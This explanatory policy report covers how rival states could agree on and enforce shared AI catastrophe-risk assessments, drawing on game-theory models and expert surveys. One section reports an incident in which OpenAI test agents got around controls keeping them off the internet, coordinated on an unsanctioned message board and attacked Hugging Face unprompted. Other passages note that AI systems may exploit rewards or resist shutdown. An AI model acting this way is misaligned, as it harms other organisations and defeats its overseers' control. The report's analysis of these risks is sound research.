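# Enforcing shared international AI risk assessments when states gain from defecting

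## What a binding shared risk assessment would have to do

Companies in the United States and China are building artificial intelligence (AI) that some of its developers think could cause a catastrophe. A shared international risk assessment would be a judgement, accepted by rival governments, of how likely and how severe such a catastrophe would be, together with the evidence and reasoning behind it. Under a binding assessment, governments would also owe one another some action, such as halting a type of development, once the assessed danger reached an agreed level. But a state could sign the agreement, watch its rival slow down, and continue development in secret.

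Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A few years ago such systems answered questions and produced text. They now write code, help scientists find medicines and increasingly act with little human supervision (Dickinson, *AI explained*, UN News, 2026). An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by itself on a user's behalf. Superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, does not yet exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) places it one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. That step might be short, because AI already helps engineers build its successors, and better AI would help more. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement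 and production before they change an economy.

The main physical input is compute, which Gan (2026) uses to mean the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two rival states. Engineers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Compute appeals to treaty designers because it is bulky and sits in few places. The United States holds 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, according to UN scientific panel figures reported by The National in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). But a laboratory uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research, so counting chips does not show what they are being used for.

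### Accident, misuse and conflict

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, through accident, misuse or conflict.

An accident in this sense need not involve a malfunction. Developers train many AI systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues worry about a system far cleverer than its makers that pursues a goal they never meant to give it. Such a system would have a reason to resist shutdown, since being shut down would defeat almost any goal. This outcome is usually called loss of control. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) as a state in which people can no longer count on being able to steer,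 restrain or halt an AI system that acts by itself.

Misuse requires only an obedient system and a person with bad intentions, who might want to build a new biological weapon or launch a crippling cyberattack. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and the panel's co-chair, has said science cannot rule out catastrophic harm from AI "either on its own or due to malicious users" (The Straits Times, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*).

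Conflict is the oldest of these dangers. Automated forces would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A government might also strike while it still can if it fears that a rival's AI will soon find its missile submarines or stop its missiles in flight. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures open to a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues report his argument but answer that mistaken fears could still make states quick to attack.

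Combining accident risk and conflict risk complicates any joint estimate. Accident risk depends largely on machines and the people who run them, but conflict risk depends partly on how the estimators' own governments will behave, and each government has an interest in a flattering answer.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 made loss of control a practical worry for many governments rather than a theoretical one. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models, running with reduced safeguards, could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Then, without any human directing them to, they compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

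METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were looking for a way past the hacking test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, said so publicly the next day, and has since called the episode a "warning shot".

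The interpretation of the incident remains disputed. Bengio, speaking for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel presented a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and sidelined the familiar remedy of corporate liability. The reduced safeguards support their objection, as do the lapses in basic cybersecurity that the panel acknowledged. But poor oversight better explains why the agents were able to break in than why they tried, so the two readings are partly compatible. They still point to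 different remedies, and a joint assessment would have to accommodate disagreements of this kind.

The investigation also depended on the company's consent. OpenAI asked METR and a second research group, Redwood Research, to analyse the events, but only those between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune notes in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). No treaty gave a foreign government the right to look further, although foreign governments had cause for interest. In September Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government review then found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

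The same month, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control" (dpa-AFX, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*).

### A shared danger and a private advantage

The Australian case did little harm, but one country's test ended up on another country's computers, and that kind of spread across borders makes catastrophic AI risk an international problem. A loss of control over a far more capable system would threaten every state, including the one that built it. But even a modest lead in AI promises commercial and military gains to the state that holds it. President Trump has described the attraction as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and some analysts believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest.

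A state cannot escape the shared danger by being careful alone. Gan models a leader with the more capable AI programme and a follower some months behind, each able to cause a global catastrophe. In one scenario, the leader adopts domestic safety rules while the follower keeps racing. Two of the rules Gan tries, a monthly ceiling on risk and an enforced delay in using new models for research, lower the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the overall risk to the world. They slow the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up and both states have dangerous systems. Gan's inputs are illustrative, so the result shows only that unilateral caution could increase global risk.

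A leading state might not be able to keep the advantage to itself. Followers learn from leaders, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. If they are right, a lead is worth less, and a state gives up less by holding back. But governments act on what they believe a lead is worth. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and the American broadcaster VOA reports his view that this competition complicates any talks on cooperation.

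In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state's effort to protect itself looks like a threat to another, whose response leaves both worse off. Suppose a state builds a large data centre to defend its power grid against cyberattack. Its rival sees that the chips could also train an offensive system and builds its own data centre, which the first state takes as proof that it was right to worry. This can happen even if neither state wants dominance. AI makes the dilemma worse than missiles did because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, it is hard to count and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments can look at the same programme and reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

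A state can stop without falling behind its rival if the rival stops too. This mutual restraint works only if each side has good reason to believe that the other has stopped.

### Three separate jobs

Proposals for an international AI authority often treat three jobs as one: agreeing on an estimate of the risk, verifying what states are doing, and enforcing limits.

A shared risk estimate would need to specify a period and a condition, because a percentage means little without them. Gan uses a hazard, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to about 11 per cent over a year. A 20 per cent risk over ten years is a steady hazard of about 0.19 per cent a month, while a 20 per cent risk over one year is about 1.9 per cent a month. Two delegations could therefore sign a document that says "20 per cent" and mean monthly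 risks that differ by a factor of ten. They would also have to say whether the figure assumes that both states race, one stops, or both stop.

Suppose the leader and the follower agree that if both keep building, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 20 per cent. The leader's cabinet then reasons that if it stopped alone, the follower would keep building, so much of the danger would remain and the lead would be gone. The follower's cabinet reasons the same way about the leader. Both keep building even though they agree on the risk.

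Verification is the set of procedures by which one state gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement. It is easier for declared work, which states have reported to each other or to an inspecting body. Inspectors could count the chips at every declared site and publish accurate totals. If the two states have promised nothing, the totals only confirm that both are building. If they have promised to stop, a clean count doesn't rule out undeclared work, which a state has hidden and which takes a different kind of search to find. Detecting a violation also doesn't penalize it. As Gan points out, monitoring can expose a secret advance, meaning continued development by a state that has agreed to stop or limit it, and still leave the cheater better off than if it had complied.

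Enforcement is supposed to prevent that outcome, mainly through deterrence: a state holds back because it expects to lose more by cheating than it would gain. That expectation depends on how likely cheating is to be discovered, how early, and whether the other side would respond. A treaty that threatened sanctions for training a system above a certain size would deter very little if nobody could establish who had trained one. And if the parties had never agreed why that size was dangerous, the first state to find the limit inconvenient could dispute the limit itself instead of the finding that it had broken it.

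States can agree on limits without agreeing on the risk. A state that puts the danger at 5 per cent and a state that puts it at 40 might sign the same cap, provided each thought the other's restraint was worth limiting itself for. A shared estimate gives both states a reason to set the cap at a particular level and to change it when the evidence changes.

In 1989, American officials assessed how to verify START, a planned treaty on US and Soviet strategic nuclear weapons. By Gan's account, they treated collecting information, judging how much any cheating would matter, and having countermeasures ready in time as separate tasks. Rivals have reached agreements before, on nuclear arms and on ozone-depleting chemicals, and Gan argues that a pause between two AI powers would also involve a large common stake and few players, which make cooperation easier. But arms control is rare, and missile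 inspectors knew the purpose of what they were inspecting, which AI inspectors may not.

### What existing bodies can do

No existing body can both assess catastrophic AI risk and bind states to act on the assessment. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN panel could give governments shared evidence. But the panel's reports are non-prescriptive and its remit covers only the non-military domain, which leaves out much of the danger from conflict. The incident channel that the US and China agreed to in September is for warnings about accidents and attacks, and the experts VOA interviewed did not expect it to grow into comprehensive governance.

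Proposals for something stronger are at an early stage. In September António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, drew attention to a call for states to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. As proposed, the institution would have no stated power to make states stop. At a summit in Barbados in November he asked member states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wanted them to establish it by next year, with independent oversight, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*.

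Biometric Update describes an emerging layered arrangement in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments write and enforce the obligations, and independent evaluators check compliance. Who will hold the power to enforce is still unsettled. National enforcement may be enough against a company that skimps on compliance in its own country, but it is a weak safeguard when the government itself is running a secret programme or stands to gain from one.

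## When a state gains by breaking an agreement

A government tempted to run a secret AI programme has to compare the likely results of cheating with those of keeping its word, and both depend on what its rival does. Game theory, the mathematical study of such decisions, represents how much a state values each outcome with a number called a payoff.

In a prisoners' dilemma, cheating is the best choice whatever the rival does. Both states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each does best by racing while the other holds back, and neither wants to hold back alone, so both race. In a stag hunt, restraint is the best choice if the rival also shows restraint. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although either can catch a hare alone. A hunter waits for the stag if he trusts his partner and goes after a hare if he doesn't. Mutual restraint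 and a mutual race are therefore both stable, meaning that neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

In a stag hunt, an agreement mainly has to convince each state that the other will comply. It has to do more in a prisoners' dilemma, where a state would still gain by cheating unless it expected to be caught and punished.

### The leader and the follower

Gan illustrates the choice with hypothetical numbers that are the same for the leader and the follower. Each state values survival at 1 and full strategic control at a further 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control, worth 2. If one advances in secret and the other does not respond, the first gets all the control and the other gets none. Developing AI reduces a state's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Over the whole game, the chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both survival and control is 10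 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both advance.

| Outcome for a state | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances in secret, unanswered | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

If the follower pauses, the leader gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing. If the follower races, the leader gets 1.0 by racing and 0.6 by pausing. The follower's payoffs are the same, so this is a prisoners' dilemma. Without monitoring, both states race and get 1.0 each, instead of the 2.5 each would get if both paused. Of the 1.5 that each loses, 0.9 comes from the higher risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the cost of development.

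Gan concedes that there is no evidence to guide the values he puts on survival and control. His risk figures also represent the stakes as governments perceive them, not estimates of the real danger. The example is still useful for seeing how far a risk estimate has to move before a government should change its mind.

### How the answer depends on the risk estimate

The thresholds below are own arithmetic on Gan's formulas, not results that he reports.

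A state that cheats while its rival pauses gets a payoff of 5 × (1 − p) − 0.8, where p is the chance of a catastrophe when one state advances. If it complies, it gets 2.5. When p is 20 per cent, cheating brings 3.2, so the state gains by cheating. The two payoffs are equal at 34 per cent, and above that the state does better by complying. A joint assessment that raised both governments' estimates of p from 20 to 36 per cent would therefore turn the prisoners' dilemma into a stag hunt, even before any data centres were inspected.

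That wouldn't guarantee restraint. At 36 per cent, just above the threshold, a state still gets 1.0 by racing against a racing rival and only 0.44 by waiting, so a mutual race remains stable. The state should pause only if it is at least 85 per cent sure that its rival will pause too, so a small doubt about the rival is enough to restart the race. At 40 per cent, the confidence it needs falls to 67 per cent.

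When a mutual race is dangerous enough, a state's best choice is to pause even if its rival races. If the risk is 34 per cent when only one state advances, pausing becomes the best choice once the risk from a mutual race passes 58 per cent.

| Risk if one advances | Risk if both advance | Best reply to a pausing rival | Best reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | Cheat (3.2 against 2.5) | Race (1.0 against 0.6) |
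| 36% | 40% | Pause (2.5 against 2.4) | Race (1.0 against 0.44) |
| 36% | 60% | Pause (2.5 against 2.4) | Pause (0.44 against 0.4) |
| 20% | 60% | Cheat (3.2 against 2.5) | Pause (0.6 against 0.4) |

The bottom row shows that a more frightening estimate does not always help. If assessors raise only the figure for a mutual race, each state wants to advance while the other waits, and the state left behind would rather keep waiting than join in, a situation game theorists call chicken. Detection then does little to deter a state that expects no response to its cheating. Gan finds the same problem when he replaces his mild figures with those from his own simulation, where a race carries an 80 per cent risk. At the start of the pause, the leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to a secret advance.

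A single headline figure for "the risk from AI" can't settle which row two states are in.

### Four situations in one model

Gan's two states have equal stakes, and a state that cheats successfully takes all the control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets more factors vary. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence.

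The model has four variables. The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard, and it determines who is likely to win. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where the loser gives up nothing, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence compares a catastrophe with a safe victory, so a value of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good. Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are that anyone can build superintelligence, and it makes the outcome less predictable. Each state chooses between pausing, which removes the danger, and racing, which gains speed but carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if that state wins.

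Roussel and colleagues base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5 per cent. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The estimate in an earlier survey was 31 per cent for a bad or extremely bad outcome. Choosing 15 per cent from this range is a judgement, and the conclusions depend on it.

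The model has four situations, which the paper calls Preemption, Trust, Safe Harmony and Subversion. In Preemption, both states race because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe. Trust is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause if the other does but to race if the other races. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

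The paper's formulas show how a state moves between these situations, though the figures here are this report's own calculations. Take two equally capable states, a winner who takes everything, and low uncertainty. Both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below about 1.6 times the value of victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, those boundaries drop to 0.8 and 5.9. If technological uncertainty doubles instead, they drop to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that doubts the prize is attainable has less reason to take a risk for it. Replacing the 15 per cent with 5 per cent raises the lower boundary from 1.6 to 2.9.

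A clear lead has a larger effect. Suppose the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states followed the same policy. Both race below a cost of about 1.4 and both pause above 3.6, but in between the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. No range of costs now produces a stag hunt, in which reassurance alone could help. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the concern is that the laggard will cheat, although public debate often treats the leader as the state with the most to give up.

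In the model, one state still wins when both pause, though more slowly and safely, so the "moratorium" is closer to very careful development than to the frozen programmes Gan has in mind. An agreement that actually stopped the contest would remove the fear of losing it during the pause, so the boundaries might be lower than the formulas suggest.

### The odds of winning after cheating

A state that breaks an agreement may not win by doing so. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements built on a proposed security processor that would let AI chips prove how their owners are using them. In an appendix on when such agreements are stable, they assume that the other side will discover a violation and start racing too, so cheating gives a state only a head start.

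They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of losing, like that of a catastrophe, at 0. Cooperation is stable if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the cheater wins < 1.

With victory worth 1.5 and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, a state gains by cheating only if its chance of winning is above 74 per cent. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would make such odds, roughly 3 to 1, very unlikely. If victory is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 per cent, though a catastrophe risk of a third would raise it back to about 75 per cent.

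The inequality also implies that above a certain risk, a state never gains by cheating, even if it is certain to win. That threshold is 1 minus (1 divided by the value of winning), or 33 per cent in the example. The appendix leaves out the subtraction and prints 67 per cent, which looks like a slip. Gan's example gives a similar threshold. He values full control and survival at 5 and an equal share at 3, a ratio of about 1.7, and a state whose cheating goes unanswered stops gaining at a risk of 34 per cent.

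Joining an agreement is a similar choice, except that the leader starts with better odds of winning. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would still join if it valued victory at 1.5 and put the risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent. If the leader would not join, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the follower could offer concessions.

The paper's weakest assumption is that defeat is as bad as catastrophe. The paper acknowledges that a state would probably rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by machines, and that this makes racing more attractive than its formula implies.

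### Knowing how close the rival is

A state's estimate of its odds in a race depends on what it knows about its rival, and knowing more can make the race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that choose how much safety to give up for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The fewer precautions that team has taken, the more likely a disaster is.

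In one modelled race, two teams each regard the other's success as no better than a disaster. The difference in their capabilities can be up to twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping precautions. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the model's formulas give no risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33 per cent. If each knows both, it is 42 per cent (own arithmetic). A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning carefully, so it drops precautions. A leading team that sees a rival close behind drops them to stay in front.

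The effect varies. When teams are less concerned about losing and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' strengths than for each to know only its own. It is safer still if no team knows any team's strength, including its own.

This seems to conflict with the security dilemma, in which a government that can't see its rival's programme assumes the worst, but the uninformed teams in the model assume an average rival. They also can't agree to stop, so the result applies more to a race already under way than to a treaty. Even so, it gives assessors a reason to separate information about the technology's risks from information about each state's progress. A finding that systems above a certain capability are hard to control may discourage both states from building them, while a table showing that the follower is three months behind may lead both to hurry. Roussel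 and colleagues conjecture that uncertainty about the size of the gap would make a moratorium easier to sustain, but they haven't modelled this.

### Is the race a prisoners' dilemma at all?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They grant two assumptions made by advocates of racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. But they argue that a rival would then have reason to attack before the project was finished. If the project survived the attack, its owner might lose control of a system able to defeat any army. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own constitution. A state that understood these risks would not want superintelligence if it believed its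 rival would refrain from building it.

They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint while the rival races. (Their table matches their text only if the column player's payoff is listed first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. Under Gan's formulas, that chance had to be 85 per cent just past the threshold. Both games are stag hunts, but they require very different levels of trust, so knowing that a game is a stag hunt is little help in judging how strict an agreement must be.

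Katzke and Futerman also show how fear of a rival can lead a state to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose the United States is close to building it and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it does. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, ending in either lost control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds, because stopping seems riskier. If inspections convinced it that the chance of a Chinese programme was only 5 per cent, it would stop for the same reason.

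Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether pulling ahead in AI would give a state a decisive advantage. They suspect that AI improves in many steps, and that a lead of one step would not be enough to dominate a rival. Domination might require a lead of many steps, and a rival falling that far behind could steal or sabotage the leading system. They start from a prisoners' dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Because a race is dangerous, they cut the 2 to 1, which leaves the dilemma in place. Because they doubt that the lead would be decisive, they then cut the 4 to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing while its rival holds back.

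This result is weaker than it looks, because a state that expects restraint is indifferent between racing and holding back, while a state with any doubt about its rival still does better by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact numbers, and add that human extinction may be far worse than a rival's dominance, which would count further against racing. They also argue, separately from the table, that a state that races makes its rival more likely to race. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they consider that case unrealistic.

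Supporters of racing can reply that the payoff for racing alone should go back to 4. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a blunt version of this reply before disputing it: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If a successful secret advance brings lasting dominance at an acceptable risk, the game is a prisoners' dilemma again. The dangers of a mutual race don't change that, because they make that outcome worse for both states without making it less tempting to race alone.

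Overtaking a rival may not bring such dominance. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause passes the leader, but the leader resumes development on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower's temporary lead is decisive only if it can act on it before the leader catches up, for instance by disabling the leader's data centres.

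In other models, too, the game depends on the assumptions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2026) allows for beliefs about costs and timelines, and Roussel and colleagues credit it with bringing the two games into one framework. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that existential risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

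The disagreement is about what a state expects to gain from racing alone, which outsiders can't observe. A government may sincerely call the race a stag hunt while its rival privately sees a prisoners' dilemma. It would be safer to design an agreement for the prisoners' dilemma, the harder case, because unnecessary monitoring would do much less harm than misplaced trust.

### When each state trusts its own programme more

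The models mostly assign both states the same risk, but each real government may believe that its own engineers are careful and the other side's are reckless.

Suppose the leader and the follower sign a joint assessment that puts the risk from a lone secret programme at 35 per cent, which in Gan's example is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. Each government accepts that figure as an average, but privately assumes that the risk is 30 per cent for its own programme and 40 per cent for its rival's. Cheating is then worth 2.7 to each of them, more than the 2.5 from compliance, so they face a prisoners' dilemma again (own arithmetic).

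A state that considers its rival's programme the dangerous one also has more reason not to wait. A joint assessment would therefore have to estimate the risk of each state's programme, or of a specified type of programme that neither state could claim to have improved on. Both governments would probably resist a published verdict on their own laboratories.

### When the danger makes the prize look bigger

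A demonstration that an AI system can find missile submarines would alarm both governments and also show each of them what it could gain by having the system first.

In Gan's example, a state gains by cheating only if the risk from a lone programme is below 34 per cent. Doubling the value of control from 4 to 8 raises that threshold to 43 per cent. This is above the 40 per cent he assigns to a mutual race, so a state would gain by cheating across the whole range of risks he allows for a lone programme. Doubling the value of survival instead lowers the threshold to 30 per cent. Doubling both raises it to 40 per cent, because the costs of development then matter less (own arithmetic).

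Roussel and colleagues' model measures the cost of a catastrophe relative to the value of victory, so its results don't change if governments come to think that both are twice as large. This weakens one of their more hopeful conclusions, that a self-interested moratorium may be closer than people think if the other variables stay the same. They infer this from what they argue is governments' growing fear of losing control of AI. As evidence, they cite an open letter for a pause that gathered more than 30,000 signatures in 2023, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the founding of national AI safety institutes.

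Katzke and Futerman offer a partial answer, arguing that the probability of catastrophe should rise with the prize. A system able to overpower every army could also overpower the state that built it. And to get so far ahead of its rivals, a state would need extremely rapid progress, which would leave its engineers little time to learn how to control the system.

Gan's formulas give that answer some support. However large the value of control becomes, the threshold never rises above 55 per cent, because a state that complies keeps half the control and a 90 per cent chance of surviving to use it. If evidence of enormous power also convinced both governments that a lone programme had more than a 55 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, neither would gain by cheating. But this ceiling assumes an equal split. It would be about 78 per cent for a follower that expected only a quarter of the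 control, so a state that thought the agreement unfair could still be tempted by a programme it considered likely to destroy it.

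## Why experts and governments disagree about the risk

In Gan's example, two governments that put the risk from a lone secret programme at 36 per cent can keep a pause going if they trust each other, but at 20 per cent each has a reason to cheat. Experts disagree by far more than that. One of the largest surveys of AI researchers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

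Estimates of the risk differ partly because people are answering different questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10 per cent within the next decade. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 per cent with no date.

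Converted to a monthly risk, Williams's figure is about 37 times as high as 10 per cent over a decade (own arithmetic), and Irving's can't be converted. Agreeing on the period and conditions in advance would remove this part of the disagreement, but a joint assessment would still have to reconcile differing estimates from people who had answered the same question.

### One estimate in three steps

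Suppose the leader and the follower each ask their own experts how likely it is that an AI system will escape human control and cause mass death by 2050. Both teams split the question into the same steps, with these invented figures:

| Step | Leader's experts | Follower's experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI capable of causing the catastrophe exists by 2050 | 40% | 80% | 2 |
| Its safeguards fail, if it exists | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
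| Nobody contains the failure, if the safeguards fail | 25% | 50% | 2 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 (the three multiplied) | 2% | 20% | 10 |

The two teams' results differ by a factor of ten, even though each could find the other's estimate at every step reasonable. Agreeing on one step wouldn't narrow the gap much. If the leader's experts accepted the follower's estimate of 80 per cent for dangerous capability, their result would rise only from 2 to 4 per cent.

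Breaking the risk into parts shows the teams what to argue about. Tests of AI systems provide evidence about the arrival of dangerous capabilities, while security breaches and near misses provide evidence about whether safeguards hold. Containment depends on how quickly people would notice a failure and whether they could still shut the system down.

Estimating the risk of a disaster by multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it can be misleading. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For example, an AI system able to defeat its safeguards is probably harder to contain than ordinary faulty software. Long chains also lower the estimate, because careful people rarely give any step a probability as high as 95 per cent, and eight steps at 70 per cent each multiply to less than 6 per cent. A chain also covers only one route to disaster.

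Sceptics can answer that leaving a step out is just as misleading. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the collapse of civilisation does not imply extinction, because some further mechanism would have to kill every survivor. If one catastrophe in five killed everyone, the follower's 20 per cent would mean a 4 per cent chance of extinction. But the paper also allows that extinction could come without a collapse first, so the extra step doesn't belong in every chain.

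In a well-known estimate, Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps and put the risk from AI systems that seek power against human wishes at more than 10 per cent. Reviewers who used the same model reached different probabilities, as *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* recounts, so using the same steps does not guarantee the same result.

### What surveys and forecasting panels found

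AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024. The figures here come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment, with no deadline, was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across three wordings of the question, 51 per cent of respondents put the probability at 10 per cent or more, and 26 per cent put it at 25 per cent or more.

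The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023, but this probably overstates the change, because people tend to answer in round numbers, which makes a median jump. The mean rose less sharply, from the 16.2 per cent that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports for the earlier round.

Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object to how the survey frames its questions about extinction. AI Impacts defends the survey in its *FAQ*, noting that four versions of the question produced similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5 per cent for three and 10 per cent for the other. The criticism applies more strongly to forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The date for the same odds was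 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap.

Survey results also depend on who responds. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to, so the survey probably underrepresents them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found those in academia more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the companies. Company researchers see more of what is coming, but they also work among people who have bet their careers on it. Self-selection can be extreme. At a public Harvard event on existential risk from AI, the median audience estimate was between 40 and 60 per cent before the discussion began.

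The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry figures, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered the risk of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population. The panel's medians from late spring 2026 come from a Bloomberg article, which the Greek site Insider.gr carried as *Bloomberg*. They appear below with the other results, including those from the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament.

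| Group | Date of answers | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or lasting disempowerment, no deadline | 10% |
| Panel experts | Spring 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| Panel superforecasters | Spring 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people | 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050, 2.4% by 2100 |
| Tournament experts | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 12% by 2100 |
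| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2% by 2100 |

The fall from 12 to 5 per cent among experts does not show a trend, since the two groups contained different people. The 10 per cent from AI Impacts is also not directly comparable with the panel's figures, because only AI Impacts would count a world in which machines had taken power without mass killing.

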